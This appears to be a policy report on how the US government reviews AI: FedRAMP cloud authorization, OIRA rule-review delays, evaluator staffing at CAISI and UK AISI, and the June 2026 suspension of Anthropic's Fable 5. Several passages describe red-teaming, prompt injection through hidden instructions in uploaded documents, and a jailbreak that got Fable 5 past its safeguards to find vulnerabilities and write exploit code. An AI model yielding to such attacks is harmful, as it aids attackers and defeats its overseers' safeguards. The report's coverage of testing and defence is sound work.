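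Class A shortens the wait by postponing part of the review. According to FedRAMP, a vendor can qualify with a SOC 2 Type II report, an audit many companies already commission for commercial customers. Once the vendor has a federal customer, it has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher. Agencies can therefore start using a service before it has had a full FedRAMP assessment, but their authorizing officials have less evidence to judge it by.

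FedRAMP announced on 2 November that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, had received the first full Class C certification. FedRAMP had begun accepting Class C applications on 31 August, so its part of the process took at most nine weeks. Perplexity's preparation took additional time. By 2 November, ChatGPT had a pilot certification in Class C and Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B. Nearly 100 products were in process, including some from Anthropic and Cisco.

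Early in November, FedRAMP's online marketplace listed 557 certified services, 37 of them under 20x. The earlier total of just over 350 plus the 144 authorizations of fiscal year 2025 comes to about 500, so the list grew by only about 60 in the following 13 months. FedRAMP probably authorized somewhat more than 60, because the total falls when a service leaves the marketplace. It also lost about six weeks to the shutdown. Even so, the pace appears to have dropped well below that of 2025 once the old cases were gone, as the rate of new submissions would suggest.

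Demand may rise again soon. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications, and since August FedRAMP has offered temporary Rev5 routes to vendors that lost their sponsor or had already reached the "Ready" stage. If vendors rush to meet that deadline while the products now preparing for 20x arrive for review, FedRAMP will have to meet its 30-day target without being able to postpone everything else.

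### Permission to change a service

Faster authorization does not help an agency much if it then receives an old version of the product. Under the traditional rules, a vendor needed approval before it made a significant change to an authorized service. FedRAMP found that a few overburdened agency security teams held up these requests, so every other agency using the service had to wait for new features that commercial customers could have as soon as they were ready.

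Many vendors responded by running a separate version for the government, so that federal approvals would not slow down their commercial product. Nearly every service that FedRAMP authorized in fiscal years 2023 and 2024 was built for government customers, and FedRAMP describes such versions as less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial ones. Four vendors told GAO that duplicating functions such as vulnerability management across commercial and federal systems was costly.

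This arrangement works especially badly for AI. If a vendor released a new model about every two months, as Z.ai did in the summer of 2026, and waited four to 12 months for each approval, its federal customers would be two to six versions behind.

OMB told FedRAMP in July 2024 to let vendors make changes without advance approval. During 2025, FedRAMP tested a replacement for the approval requirement, called Significant Change Notifications, and its board voted for wide release in February 2026. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) called the old requirement one of the largest incentives for creating government-only versions. FedRAMP had argued in an early draft that officials should focus on their overall risk instead of repeating reviews of complex engineering decisions.

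Vendors now classify their own changes. As the National Law Review explains, an "adaptive" change adjusts existing parts, and the vendor can make it without consulting its federal customers. A "transformative" change adds, replaces or removes major components. FedRAMP (2026) requires vendors to explain in each notice why they chose the category and to keep records that FedRAMP can inspect. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications* (2026), a May 2026 preview of the rules, says FedRAMP can also bring back advance approval for a vendor with security problems, as a condition of a formal corrective plan.

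Agencies give up their veto over changes in exchange for current software. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, the version for the second 20x pilot, authorizing officials are expected to allow for the risk of later changes when they first sign. With an AI system, the department may also learn of a change late. Putting a new language model in the caseworkers' assistant looks like replacing a major component, but a vendor might class a small update to the same model as adaptive, and Ignyte says vendors have 14 days to report an adaptive change. The assistant's answers could therefore change up to two weeks before the department heard about it.

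## How long does OIRA take to review a rule, and why do some reviews run long?

From 1994 to 2011, OIRA took an average of 51 days to review a rule, well within its 90-day limit. In the first half of 2013 the average reached 140 days, mainly because OIRA finished reviewing many rules it had held for more than six months. By 2025 a typical review took about two and a half months. Staff shortages lengthen reviews in general, but the evidence suggests that the longest reviews involve rules that part of the government wants to delay or that different parts disagree about.

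### The 90-day limit

*Executive Order 12866*, which President Clinton signed in September 1993, sets OIRA's review procedure and limits review to "significant" rules. A rule is significant if it may affect the economy by $100 million or more a year, or materially harm an industry, public health or the environment. It is also significant if it may conflict with another agency's actions, alter the cost of benefit programmes or the rights of people in them, or raise novel legal or policy issues. A rule from the benefits department that let caseworkers rely on an AI assistant to decide who qualifies would probably be significant on the last two grounds, even if it cost little.

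Each agency sends OIRA a list of its planned rules and marks those it considers significant. OIRA then has 10 working days to add others, and it may waive review of any rule on the list. For each significant rule, the agency submits the draft text, its reasons and an assessment of costs and benefits. Rules that reach the $100 million threshold, which OIRA calls economically significant, also need a detailed comparison with the alternatives.

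OIRA has 90 days from submission to finish its review, or 45 if it has already reviewed the same material and nothing important has changed. The provision on extensions is ambiguous. It allows one extension of up to 30 days with the written approval of OMB's director "and" an extension at the request of the agency head. The Regulatory Review's *ACUS Examines Time it Takes the White House to Review Rules* (2013) treats these as two conditions for a single extension, which makes 120 days the maximum. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA)* (2025) treats them as separate ways to extend a review. On that reading, extensions requested by the agency head have no stated limit, so a rule could stay at OIRA indefinitely if the White House persuaded the agency head to keep asking.

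If OIRA has not returned a draft by the deadline, the order allows the agency to publish it. An agency head can also take a dispute to the president or vice president, whose advisers then have 60 days to make a recommendation. But nobody can enforce the deadline in court, and OIRA faces no penalty for missing it, as the advocacy group Public Citizen pointed out. Most agency heads also serve the same president as OIRA, so they have good reason not to publish without its clearance. In May 2013, Public Citizen counted 87 rules that had been at OIRA for more than 90 days, 51 of them for more than a year.

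### Time before the clock starts

The 90 days begin only when the agency formally submits a complete draft, and much of the review may happen earlier. Curtis Copeland, a former Congressional Research Service specialist, interviewed senior staff at 11 agencies for a 2013 report to the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent federal agency that advises on government procedure. Some said they needed OIRA's permission to submit a rule, and that OIRA sometimes withheld it until they had made every change it wanted. According to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*, Copeland found delays of months at this stage were common and one lasted more than a year, even though some of the rules had statutory or court-ordered deadlines.

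Copeland also found economically significant rules that OIRA had approved within a day or two of submission. No one could study a long cost-benefit analysis that quickly, so the real review must have happened before submission. OIRA had already told GAO, for *OMB's Role in Reviews of Agencies' Draft Rules* (2003), that its influence was greatest during informal review, before agencies submitted their drafts.

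Informal review makes OIRA's reported review times shorter than the delays agencies experience. A rule that spends eight months in informal review and two days in formal review counts as a two-day review in the records and lowers the average. Informal review also leaves no public record of what OIRA changed, which is why some agency leaders refused to take part.

ACUS recommended that agencies, not OIRA, decide when a draft is ready, and that the review clock start when a senior agency official approves the complete package. It also recommended that agencies and OIRA consult earlier to settle disputes before submission. The Center for Progressive Reform's *CPR Scholars*, a response from legal academics, objected that more early contact would expand the undocumented part of the process and probably not shorten the formal part.

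Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) estimated that formal OIRA review takes up about 6–10% of the time needed to make a rule. The rest includes informal review as well as the agency's own research, drafting and public consultation, so the estimate understates OIRA's share of the delay by an unknown amount.

### The jump in 2012 and 2013

Copeland found that the average review time did not exceed 62 days in any year from 1994 to 2011. It rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 days in the first half of 2013, and the number of long reviews rose even faster.

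| Completed reviews | Average | Over 90 days | Over six months | Over a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, 1994–2011 | 51 days | 68 reviews in 2010 | Under 2% | – |
| All agencies, 2012 | 79 days | 133 reviews | – | – |
| All agencies, first half of 2013 | 140 days | 93 reviews (over 40%) | 63 reviews (nearly 30%) | 27 reviews (nearly 13%) |
| Nuclear regulator, July 2025 to September 2026 | 63 days | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | None |

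OIRA reviewed 500 to 700 rules a year in this period, according to the Congressional Research Service, so the 68 late reviews in 2010 were roughly one in eight of that year's total.

Copeland's percentages imply that OIRA completed about 215 reviews in the first half of 2013. The 27 that lasted more than a year took at least 9,855 days in total, about a third of the time that all 215 spent at OIRA. The 63 that lasted more than six months, including those 27, took more than half of it. The other 150 or so therefore averaged no more than about 90 days. Agencies could still expect an answer on a routine rule roughly on time, but might wait years for one on a stuck rule.

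The 140-day average also exaggerated how slow OIRA was by then, because it included old cases that OIRA was finally clearing. ACUS's *Statement #18* (2013) provides a better measure by grouping rules by when they arrived at OIRA rather than when they left. Only 10% of the rules submitted between September 2012 and February 2013 took more than six months. Over the summer of 2013, the number of rules pending for more than a year fell from 51 to 27, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center counted 21 in March 2014.

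Some of these old cases ended in withdrawal, which closes the file without OIRA approving the draft or explaining what is wrong with it. The Center for Progressive Reform noticed that long-overdue reviews of prominent rules were increasingly ending this way. The review of the Environmental Protection Agency's proposed list of "chemicals of concern" ended in withdrawal in September 2013, after 1,214 days. Withdrawals and approvals both reduce the count of pending reviews, so the count alone doesn't show how many rules OIRA approved.

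### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, an annual survey of regulation, Crews (2026) counted 449 reviews in 2025, down from 554 in 2024. Of the 2025 reviews, 98 concerned economically significant rules. Crews put the typical review at about 75 days, about 50% longer than the 1994–2011 average but still under the limit.

Little's law gives a rough check on Crews's figure of 75 days. Ballotpedia's *Completed OIRA review of federal administrative agency rules* recorded 450 completed reviews in 2025 and 111 pending on 5 January 2026. If that backlog was typical of the year, the average wait was about 90 days (111 ÷ 450 = 0.25 years). Ballotpedia's figures for 2024 were 554 and 97, which give 64 days. Crews's figure lies between the two. The increase suggests that reviews slowed in 2025, although one count in January may not represent the whole year.

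OIRA's workload also grew in April 2025, when historically independent regulators had to start submitting significant rules for review. The Federal Reserve's monetary policy decisions remained exempt. The early reviews were quick. OIRA finished its first review of a Federal Communications Commission rule since 1982 on 22 May, five weeks after the date OMB had set for agencies to start submitting rules.

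The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules took longer. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026) gives an average of 70 days up to 1 September 2026, but this includes four pending reviews, one of which had already lasted 358 days. The 20 finished reviews averaged 63 days, with a median of about 50. All four rules that the commission submitted in 2025 spent more than 110 days at OIRA. The 17 reviews that began and ended in 2026 averaged 47 days, and only one took more than 90.

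Technical difficulty explains little of this variation. OIRA cleared a new framework for licensing advanced reactors, one of the most complicated rules on the list, in 26 days. The rule pending for 358 days is about alternatives to the use of credit ratings. The commission may have settled the reactor framework with OIRA before submitting it. The administration was also eager for new reactors, so this complex rule could move faster than a minor one that nobody was pressing for.

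In October 2025, OIRA's acting head, Jeffrey Clark, issued a memo that cut the maximum review time for rules that reduce regulation from 120 days to 28, and to 14 for the repeal of rules that an agency considers "facially unlawful" (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, 2026). Clark blamed the "ossification" of rulemaking for slowing the administration's agenda (The Regulatory Review, *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process*, 2025). Susan Dudley, a former head of OIRA, worried that the shorter limits would make analysis less rigorous and reduce coordination between agencies.

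The new limits are not firm either. They are presumptive, and Regulation Writers' *Streamlining the Review of Deregulatory Actions* (2025) notes that the memo allows more time for complex reviews. Only six of the 17 nuclear reviews that began and ended in 2026 took 28 days or less. Some of those rules may not have qualified for the shorter limit, but the proposal *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing* sounds as if it should have, and its review took 78 days.

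### Too few staff, or too little agreement?

OIRA is a small office that has shrunk as its duties have grown. It had 90 posts in 1981, 46 in 2012 and a low of 43 in 2015, and it expected to have 58 in 2025. Not all of its staff review rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, about a third worked in branches that cover particular fields, such as health or transport, in January 2025, and others worked on statistics, privacy and information policy. OIRA must also approve the forms and surveys that agencies send to the public, and can have more than 1,000 of those requests under review at once.

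Several of the officials who spoke to Copeland blamed the delays on staffing. According to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *CSS Calls for OIRA Reforms to Enable Public Protections Agenda*, one thought that OIRA should have twice as many desk officers, the staff who handle individual rules. In a report by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2016), former heads of OIRA also wanted more staff, especially technical and scientific staff.

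The best statistical evidence supports them in part. Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016), in *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, assembled data on more than 22,000 rules OIRA had reviewed and tested whether politics, the office's capacity, or both together explained how long reviews took. Politics mattered, but reviews were also longer when OIRA had too few staff and too much work. Even priority rules need staff to review them, and when capacity was low, the president was less able to speed them up.

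The dataset is so large that one unusual year probably doesn't explain the finding. Its size also means it must include many rules from before 1993, because OIRA has reviewed at most 700 a year since then. OIRA reviewed a much larger share of all rules before 1993, so staffing could have a larger or smaller effect on today's narrower set of reviews. The study is also observational. Staffing falls and workloads rise in particular years under particular presidents, and even a careful model may not fully separate those influences.

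Staffing does not explain the jump in review times in 2012 and 2013 well. OIRA had 46 posts in 2012, the same as in each year from 2007 to 2009, when reviews took no more than 62 days on average. It lost two posts in 2013. A small loss can sharply slow an office already working near its limit, but that would have delayed new submissions too, and OIRA was finishing most of those within six months. The number of reviews older than a year then fell by almost half in four months with no significant increase in staff. The leadership had changed, however. Howard Shelanski became head of OIRA in June 2013 and called reducing long reviews a top priority.

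Political caution fits the timing better. Officials told Copeland that people in the White House were worried about issuing costly or controversial rules in an election year. The Washington Post heard similar accounts from seven current and former administration officials, who described delays of up to a year for rules on health insurance, water pollution and silica dust, which damages workers' lungs. Claims Journal's *White House Slowed Rules in Election Year, Advisory Body Says* (2013) describes a food-safety rule that stayed at OIRA from November 2011 to July 2013. These accounts are mostly anonymous and come from agencies that wanted their rules published, but the long reviews did build up before the 2012 election and clear after it.

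Disputes between agencies are harder to separate from politics, because OIRA sends each draft to other departments and White House offices for comment. Sunstein (2013), who ran OIRA during President Obama's first term, wrote that much of what an agency hears from OIRA during a review comes from elsewhere in the government rather than from OIRA itself. Sunstein had reason to favor this account because he was in charge when many of the delays began, but the agency officials Copeland interviewed also said that other agencies and offices were taking longer than before to comment.

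Weak analysis by the agencies probably explains some individual delays. OIRA can return a poor draft with a written explanation, which stops the review clock and makes clear who has to act next. Officials said OIRA was reluctant to do this, so drafts that needed more work would have stayed there and counted as late reviews. But it is hard to see why agencies' analysis would have become so much worse in one year.

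The explanations imply different remedies. ACUS asked for more staff, or for agencies to lend some of theirs. It also proposed that after 180 days at most, OIRA should either return a rule or tell the public why it was late. The Center for Progressive Reform opposed adding staff, arguing that OIRA had enough people for the roughly 100 economically significant rules it received each year and should stop spending so much effort on the 500 to 800 others. This would reduce the workload but give up review of low-cost rules that raise new legal questions or conflict with another agency's work, which the executive order covers. Neither more staff nor fewer cases would resolve a disagreement between two departments.

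A disputed rule waiting for a White House decision takes up almost none of a desk officer's time, unlike the large cases in the queueing examples, which kept the reviewer busy while other cases waited. OIRA could therefore process new rules at a normal pace while 51 old ones sat for more than a year.

### What an AI reviewer could copy

OIRA keeps its workload manageable by reviewing only some rules. In 2025, agencies issued 2,441 final regulations and OIRA completed 449 reviews. Some of those reviews were of proposals, so OIRA examined fewer than one in five of the final regulations. A central AI office could be just as selective, and would have to be if departments had thousands of uses to submit. OIRA can also overrule an agency's view that a rule is not significant, a safeguard missing from OMB's policy on high-impact AI, under which departments classify their own uses. A central office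 could check a list of planned uses in far less time than it would take to evaluate them.

Such a list would go out of date faster than OIRA's. An agency that wants to change a rule normally has to write a new one, which goes back to OIRA if it is significant. But the benefits department's assistant could start as a way to search the manual and gradually begin advising on who qualifies, with no new purchase or document to alert anyone. A central office would need to ask departments how staff were using their systems, as well as what the departments bought them for.

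OIRA's default, which lets an agency publish a rule once the review deadline passes, would be riskier for AI. An agency that publishes a rule without clearance has normally done its own analysis and consulted the public, and people harmed by the rule can still challenge it in court. But if only a central office had the skills to test AI systems, a missed deadline would let a department use a system that no qualified person had examined. A limited trial, in which caseworkers checked every answer until the review was finished, would be a safer default.

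How an office counts its time matters as much as the length of the deadline. FedRAMP's 30-day target excludes the time an application spends with the vendor. The Center for Progressive Reform opposed a similar rule for OIRA, arguing that reviewers could send agencies more and more questions without hurting their own record. An AI office could avoid this by publishing the days each case spent with reviewers and the total days since the department first made contact, along with the age of each pending case.

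The causes of OIRA's longest delays are less likely to arise in an office that reviews AI systems. Other departments have little reason to object if the benefits department adopts an assistant for its own staff, and a president is unlikely to hold up most such purchases until after an election. An AI office's slowest cases would more often be systems that are hard to test, which would occupy its few experts for weeks and delay the reviews waiting behind them. Bolton and colleagues' finding about capacity therefore applies to AI more directly than the election delays of 2012 do. However, an AI office would need people who can test software, whereas OIRA's reviewers are mainly economists and lawyers.

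## How much expertise do governments have to evaluate AI?

Britain and the United States each have a small office of specialists who can test advanced AI models, and the American one has a budget of $10 million a year. Government departments have many more systems to evaluate, must judge each one in its actual use, and have few specialists. How much this shortage delays adoption depends on how many uses need a specialist, which is roughly one in eight, going by how departments classify their own uses.

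### What an evaluation consumes

In July 2026 CAISSI published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) under its former name, CAISI. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight language model from China, which means anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The center's staff measured the model's general abilities, skill at cyberattacks, resistance to hijacking and readiness to refuse dangerous requests.

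Evaluators need access to the system. Because Z.ai had published the weights, CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own rented servers without asking the company. It reached the American comparison models, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, through cloud services. For the ability tests it used versions with some safeguards switched off, because a model's refusal to write attack code doesn't show whether it could. The public cannot get these versions, so such testing depends on the developer's cooperation. Developers frequently provide it, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A department buying a finished assistant would have to negotiate similar access in its contract.

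Evaluators also need computing power and the skill to set the model up properly. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on some of Nvidia's most powerful chips. It chose a compressed version of the model because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its own users, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the setup. On mathematics tests, the model scored 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommended, so an evaluator who left the prompt out would have underrated the model.

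Running a finished test can be cheap. The British and American institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model, tried to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, charged at most $3.48 per million tokens for its V4 Pro model, so ten full-length attempts would cost about $3,500 at that price. The leading American models cost more, and an evaluation includes many such tests. Experts also had to build the network before the test could be run.

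Good tests are expensive partly because some of them must stay secret. A model may have seen public questions during training, which inflates its score. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model looked about two months behind the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own set. It scored 74% on a public test of fixing software bugs, close to the 79% scored by Anthropic's Opus 4.6. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

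Tests of dangerous knowledge require specialists in the field. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale AI built it with CAISI. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. The partners announced their agreement in February 2025 and published the test 20 months later, in October 2026, though some of that time probably went on choosing a topic and a method. CAISI's biology test for GLM-5.2 was less demanding because it measured whether the model answered sensitive questions, and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct.

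CAISI already had its tests and worked quickly, whereas an office evaluating the benefits department's assistant would have to write its tests first. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published the assessment on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Z.ai released the next version four weeks after that. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Chinese model, came out 36 days after the model in late 2025, according to NIST. The British and American institutes published their Kimi K3 results seven days after its release, but they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the result had a wider margin of error.

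### The specialist institutes

CAISI's budget of $10 million a year is about one-eighth of that of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November. That puts UK AISI's budget at around $80 million. If one specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. UK AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, besides its policy and operations teams.

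Britain has also recruited people who have built advanced AI. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, led a governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026) describes four such people spending part of a day trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make anthrax. When it refused, they turned to their own algorithm.

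The American center had nevertheless completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, including some of unreleased models. That is roughly 20 a year since it began work in 2024. Even if the center had spent its whole budget on them, they would have cost an average of about $500,000 each. The total federal cost is harder to determine, because evaluators from other agencies may take part and their pay comes from other budgets. The evaluations also vary in depth, and one that took a week counts the same as one that took a month.

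Leadership changes have made the center's position less secure. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became the center's acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November the center still had no permanent leader.

Control of CAISSI has shifted towards the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials there. They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, whom the commerce secretary had invited to co-manage the center six months earlier. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently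 been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften findings to please the industry, while others expect closeness to the president to bring the center more influence and perhaps more money.

The center also publishes less than it did. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Executive Order 14409, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July, and NIST has since posted an item on GLM-5.3, guidance on responding to incidents during AI training, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things. The reports on individual models after June covered Chinese ones, so departments learned little about the American models they are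 most likely to buy.

Departments cannot reuse an evaluation that they cannot read, so the center's work is less useful to the rest of government when it is not published. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) makes a similar case for outsiders, arguing that open findings help researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The administration had a reason for caution, since it was worried about the use of advanced models in cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a detailed report on a model's abilities could help an attacker choose one. A report without the sensitive results could still show departments how well a model resists hijacking.

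The US government as a whole can do more than CAISSI's budget suggests. The National Security Agency, which leads the classified test for covered frontier models, has far more money and many more cyber specialists. NIST also has a separate programme for testing AI in particular fields, and its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). But none of these specialists is responsible for testing whether a benefits assistant reads an income limit correctly.

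The European Union relies more on law than the other two. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, had more than 125 staff in 2025, according to the European Commission. That figure includes lawyers, economists and administrators, so it is not directly comparable with Britain's 100 technical staff. National authorities are supposed to enforce most of the rules on particular uses of AI. The EU's AI Act gave member states until 2 August 2025 to designate these authorities, and many missed the deadline.

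### Ordinary departments

OMB's December 2024 inventory of federal AI listed more than 1,700 uses. Departments had classed 227 of them as likely to affect people's rights or safety, the category that preceded high-impact AI. In July 2025 GAO found that AI uses at 11 agencies had grown from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and that generative AI uses had grown from 32 to 282. Officials told GAO that they struggled to find enough technical resources and money.

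The government lost some of the people who could have helped evaluate AI. In January 2025 the US Digital Service, a White House team of technologists who repaired agencies' systems, became the US DOGE Service, and 21 of its staff resigned together the next month. In March, GSA closed 18F, its in-house group of software developers and designers. Neither team specialised in evaluating AI, but both had tested software with its intended users, which is close to what a deployment evaluation requires.

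Replacements have arrived slowly. The administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to recruit about 1,000 technologists. By early June 2026 it had brought in ten, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Executive Order 14409 directed OPM to hire more cyber specialists through the programme within 60 days. A programme's first months are a poor guide to its later pace, since it has to advertise posts and screen applicants before anyone can start. Even so, an agency that needed an evaluator in the first half of 2026 was unlikely to get one through the Tech Force.

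### How many evaluators would departments need?

A rough calculation shows the size of the gap. It rests on these assumptions:

- Departments have 2,000 AI uses, a round number somewhat above the 2024 inventory, and 250 of them are high-impact.
- Evaluating one use takes three specialists four weeks, or 12 person-weeks, including the time to write its tests.
- Each evaluated use needs a fresh evaluation every year, because vendors replace their models.
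- A specialist works 44 weeks a year.

The high-impact uses would then need 250 × 12 ÷ 44 = 68 full-time specialists. Giving every use the same treatment would take 545.

| Who gets a specialist's attention | Specialists needed |
|---|---|
| Every use | 545 |
| High-impact uses only | 68 |
| High-impact uses, and a one-day check of all the others | 76 |
| The same, with a fifth of the specialists' time kept free | 95 |

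The last row includes the spare capacity needed to keep the queue short. At $250,000 each, 95 specialists would cost about $24 million a year, more than twice CAISSI's budget. That is not a large sum for the government, since the Department of Veterans Affairs alone spent about $10 million on sponsoring cloud services.

The weakest assumption is that a full evaluation takes 12 person-weeks. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 within about three weeks of its release, but CAISI already had most of the tests it used. A department starting from nothing might need much longer for its first evaluation and much less time for its fifth. The staffing totals for full evaluations are proportional to the time each one takes, so at 24 person-weeks each, evaluating the high-impact uses would take 136 people. It would also take 136 if the number of uses doubled, as it nearly did at GAO's 11 agencies in a single year.

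### Which uses need a specialist?

One reading of these numbers is that a shortage of experts limits safe adoption. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it*, an October 2026 commentary in Federal News Network, argued that any collective action on AI must include rebuilding the government's expertise. The estimate supports this for high-impact uses. The Tech Force hired ten people in about six months, and at that rate the government would need more than three years to find 68, even if every recruit became an AI evaluator. Departments would also compete for them with CAISI, the intelligence agencies and the AI companies.

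The other reading is that the government needs to get better at separating high-impact uses from the rest more than it needs hundreds of evaluators. This reading is based on the 1,750 uses that are not high-impact. A tool that drafts meeting notes or finds a page in a manual can do some harm, but its users can usually see its mistakes, and a specialist's evaluation would mostly delay it.

People who know nothing about machine learning can do a good deal of the evaluation, even for high-impact uses. Suppose experienced caseworkers take 200 closed claims, decide the correct outcome of each, and compare it with the assistant's advice. At 15 minutes a claim, this takes 50 hours. If the assistant is right in 190, its estimated accuracy is 95%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The caseworkers are better qualified to do this than anyone at CAISSI, because they know the rules.

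They would need help with the statistics, though. Two hundred claims are enough to identify an assistant that is wrong a fifth of the time, but not to show whether an update has improved accuracy from 95% to 97%. That would take about 1,500 claims for each version if the department drew a separate sample for each. Average accuracy can also be high when the assistant serves one group badly, such as claimants with irregular earnings, and the department would miss this unless it sampled enough of them.

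Caseworkers are also poorly placed to find out whether someone could manipulate the assistant. A claimant could upload a letter containing hidden instructions for the model. CAISI tests for this with HijackEval, which plants malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly available attack. When an automated system kept refining the attacks, the model held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American ones. Many departments can use the results of this test, which only specialists could have built.

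This division of labour makes the shortage less severe than a comparison of the number of uses and evaluators suggests. Specialists would handle attacks, statistical design and the hardest cases, while each department's own staff would check the answers. The arrangement works only if departments classify their uses correctly, and they have a motive to choose the lighter category. If 5% of the 1,750 other uses were really high-impact, about 88 high-impact systems would go unevaluated, more than a third of the number that departments had identified (250). The one-day check in the table would need only eight specialists and is probably the best use of the first few that a government can hire.

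## What happened when the United States reviewed frontier models before release?

In June 2026 the US government held back two of the world's most capable AI models. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline for 19 days, and OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to only about 20 organisations for 13 days. The delays probably happened mainly because officials had not decided who could approve a release, or by what standard. The government had few models to examine and had worked with both developers before launch, so a backlog does not explain the delays and a shortage of testers explains them only partly.

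### An order cut from 90 days to 30

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, and the White House began work on an executive order. Under the draft that Axios described on 20 May, developers would have shared their most advanced models with the government at least 90 days before public release. President Trump planned to sign it the next day but abruptly rejected it after speaking with David Sacks, his former AI adviser. LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity* summarises Politico's reporting on three camps in the administration. Sacks put innovation first, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, and chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to give the government a voluntary first look.

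Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, largely followed the Wiles and Bessent approach. It replaced the draft's minimum of 90 days with a maximum of 30 and changed when the period ends. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's official text, gives the government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Those partners then have early access, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

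The order also says it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, so the framework did not exist when the government intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

### Fable 5, from 9 June to 1 July

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company, the US government, UK AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

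At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic employees and people inside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official confirming the department's role. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

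The letter did not specify the national security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. With it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in the result.

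If the jailbreak was serious, two governments had missed it in testing. If it was as minor as Anthropic maintained, the US government had forced a commercial product off the market over a fault it could have raised with the company first.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let a first set of organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly recorded that Anthropic, as its side of the settlement, had agreed to look for security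 risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity.

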